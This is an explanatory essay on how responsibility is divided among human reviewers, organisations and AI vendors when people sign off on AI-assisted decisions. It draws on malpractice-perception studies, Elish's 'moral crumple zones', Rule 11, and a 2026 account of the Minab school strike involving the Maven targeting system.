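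In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who overruled an AI's correct warning. Nearly 75% said the radiologist had failed in the duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it first alone and then again with the AI. According to Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the study did not explore the reasons.

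Recording a first judgement could protect reviewers as well as measure the AI's influence. It could also become a formality, because the second reading did not help the patient in the story. Both experiments used short written cases, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and argues about the verdict. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how a trial would end, and the differences between versions of the cases are more informative.

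### Moral crumple zones and full responsibility

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish thinks blame tends to fall on the person nearest the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the driver. An operator who had limited control over what happened takes the blame, and this protects the technology and its makers.

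One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light on the control panel led the operators to think the valve was closed, but it showed only that the valve had been sent the signal to close. Much of the blame still went to the operators. In another case, Air France Flight 447, the autopilot returned control of a difficult aircraft to pilots who had little practice flying it by hand at that altitude. Elish argues that control in such systems is spread over many people and machines, while we still look for one person to hold responsible.

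The refused claim fits this pattern closely. The entry names the reviewer and records the decision as "replaced", but it doesn't name the template's developer. Still, a few accidents chosen to illustrate the pattern can't show how often operators are blamed unfairly. Operators do sometimes make bad mistakes with good equipment, and a careless operator would also claim to have had no real control.

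The opposite view is that whoever signs a document should be responsible for everything in it. American lawyers work under a rule close to this. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats a lawyer's signature on a court filing as a statement that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and that the factual claims have, or are likely to have, evidence behind them. A lawyer who files invented cases can be penalized even if a chatbot invented them. California's police report law similarly requires the officer to verify that the facts in the report are true.

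There are good reasons to hold the signer responsible. Few people would let a judge disown an order because a clerk had used Perplexity. When the signer is responsible, an injured person knows who is accountable, instead of facing several people who blame each other. If relying on an AI reduced the signer's blame, signers would have a reason to rely on it more. Someone who expects to answer for a document may also refuse to sign it without reading it.

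It is fair to hold someone fully responsible for a decision only if they could have refused to sign it. A judge can hold an order back for a week, but a caseworker with forty claims a day often can't, and has no way to inspect the template behind the draft.

The two views call for different evidence:

| In dispute | To hold the signer responsible | To show that the signer had little control |
|---|---|---|
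| The page | The display matched the signed recommendation | The display altered or hid something |
| Time | When the reviewer opened the page and decided | Daily targets, and how long they left for each claim |
| Power | The reviewer's authority to override on that day | Rewards for agreeing, or penalties for overriding |
| Knowledge | Training, and the error rates the reviewer had received | Fault reports that staff sent and managers ignored |

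Ordinary decision logs record what reviewers do but not what managers do, so they supply much more of the middle column than of the last one. An office that keeps only those logs makes it easier to blame its reviewers, even if nobody intended that. It should also keep its caseload targets, staffing levels and fault reports for as long as the decisions they affected can be challenged.

A reasonable division of responsibility would hold the reviewer accountable for what the page showed and what they had time to check, and the office accountable for everything else. This would give the office a reason to fix the page and the caseload, which the reviewer can't do.

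### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US forces had chosen targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. Maven used Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Many accounts describe what went wrong, but people still disagree about who is responsible.

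The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) gives the most detailed account, citing unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's own investigation. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a military site. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the compound, apparently complete by 2017. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to that database. Before the attack, Maven cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. The command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and no one from it reviewed the site.

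Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag outdated information. The officials did not know why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target.

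Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that former military officials blamed humans, not AI, for the strike and pointed to outdated data that people had compiled. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*.

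Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in the strike at a school in Iran (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school*). In the interview itself (Manson and Chang, *Don't know if Claude AI used in strike at Iran school*), he said that Anthropic has no access to how the military used its models, but that he thought the principle of a human making the final decision "was obeyed here". Without that access, he can only be relying on the military's general practice. Even if he is right that a person made the final decision, that does not show whether the person checked the target.

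In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed in its duty to verify the target. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission believed this failure "went beyond mere negligence" and saw reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. The mission is not a court and cannot start a prosecution. The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report, and a White House spokeswoman dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which receives the report. President Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened. Iran's UN ambassador has called the use of AI in the war an instrument of aggression.

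If the officials' account is right, the label was wrong years before any AI handled the target, so even a flawless system could have recommended the site. The speed may have mattered as much as the label, because it left people less time to notice the error. The UN mission holds the state responsible for checking, but that does not settle who in the chain should have done it. Some staff apparently expected the software to check, but its maker says it was never meant to.

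Several records would narrow this down: the target's file as it stood that day, what Maven displayed, whether Claude had ranked the site, who approved it, and how long they had. The investigators may have some of them. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold their report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A draft House bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it. Those 30 days might not start for some time, because the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on, although officials say the report has been nearly complete for months.

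O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that the findings were still unreleased on 26 November. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether AI had helped identify the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it, but they have received no public answer.
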